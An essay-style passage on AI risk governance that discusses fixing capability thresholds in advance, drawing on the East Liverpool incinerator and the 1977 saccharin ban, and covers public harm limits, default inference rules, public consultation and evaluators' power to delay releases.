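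The company should also write the threshold before it has spent most of the money. In East Liverpool, Ohio, opponents of a waste incinerator feared that officials would wait for test burns before completing the risk analysis, and that by then the owners would have invested too much for the government to refuse permission, whatever the tests showed. A threshold that an AI company writes after training a model has the same weakness.

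Fixing a threshold in advance is difficult because people may later refuse to follow it. An American law of 1958 banned food additives that caused cancer in people or animals. In 1977, after saccharin caused tumours in rats, the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban it. Many Americans wanted to keep their only widely available artificial sweetener, and Congress suspended the ban. The 1958 law did not let regulators weigh the size of the risk or the value of the product. AI tests also change so quickly that a plan written a year ago may require an obsolete test. A company can reduce both problems by committing firmly to an acceptable level of risk, keeping the choice of tests flexible, and letting an outside body approve exceptions, provided that body is willing to refuse them.

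Another possibility is for a public authority to set a limit on harm while companies propose the capability thresholds and tests that would keep them within it. This leaves the value judgment to the public and the technical work to those who know the models. The weak point is converting the limit into test scores. If the authority allows a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe each year, somebody has to decide which score on a hacking test corresponds to that risk, and a company can choose a conversion that favors it. The authority therefore needs experts who can challenge the company's conversion, but most such experts currently work for AI companies or want to work for one.

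Inference guidelines could set default assumptions for the gaps that every evaluation has. A public body might decide, for example, that evaluators must treat an ability as present unless their test detects it in at least nineteen out of twenty runs on a model known to have it. Companies would know the rule in advance, and nobody could choose a different assumption for a favoured model. But defaults go out of date, and officials tend to make them cautious. The body that sets the acceptance threshold would need to know how much caution the defaults already contain, or it could accidentally add a second safety margin.

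Affected people could help choose the limits and the questions that evaluators must answer. A 1996 National Academies committee put the burden of justification on those who want to restrict participation, but it didn't think every decision needed a long consultation. One discussion could settle a procedure for many routine decisions. For AI, this might mean consulting the public about each threshold every year or two instead of about each new model. Deciding who should take part is harder, since someone in Kenya may be harmed by a model that a company in California releases under rules written in Brussels.

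Finally, evaluators could have the power to delay a decision but not to make it. If they thought the evidence was too weak to apply the threshold, they would send the case to someone more senior, who would have to order more tests or explain in public why none were needed. Similarly, the EU's panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model but can't ban it. An evaluator who disliked the threshold might call good evidence weak to hold up a release. Requiring her to name the test that would satisfy her, before anyone runs it, would make that harder.
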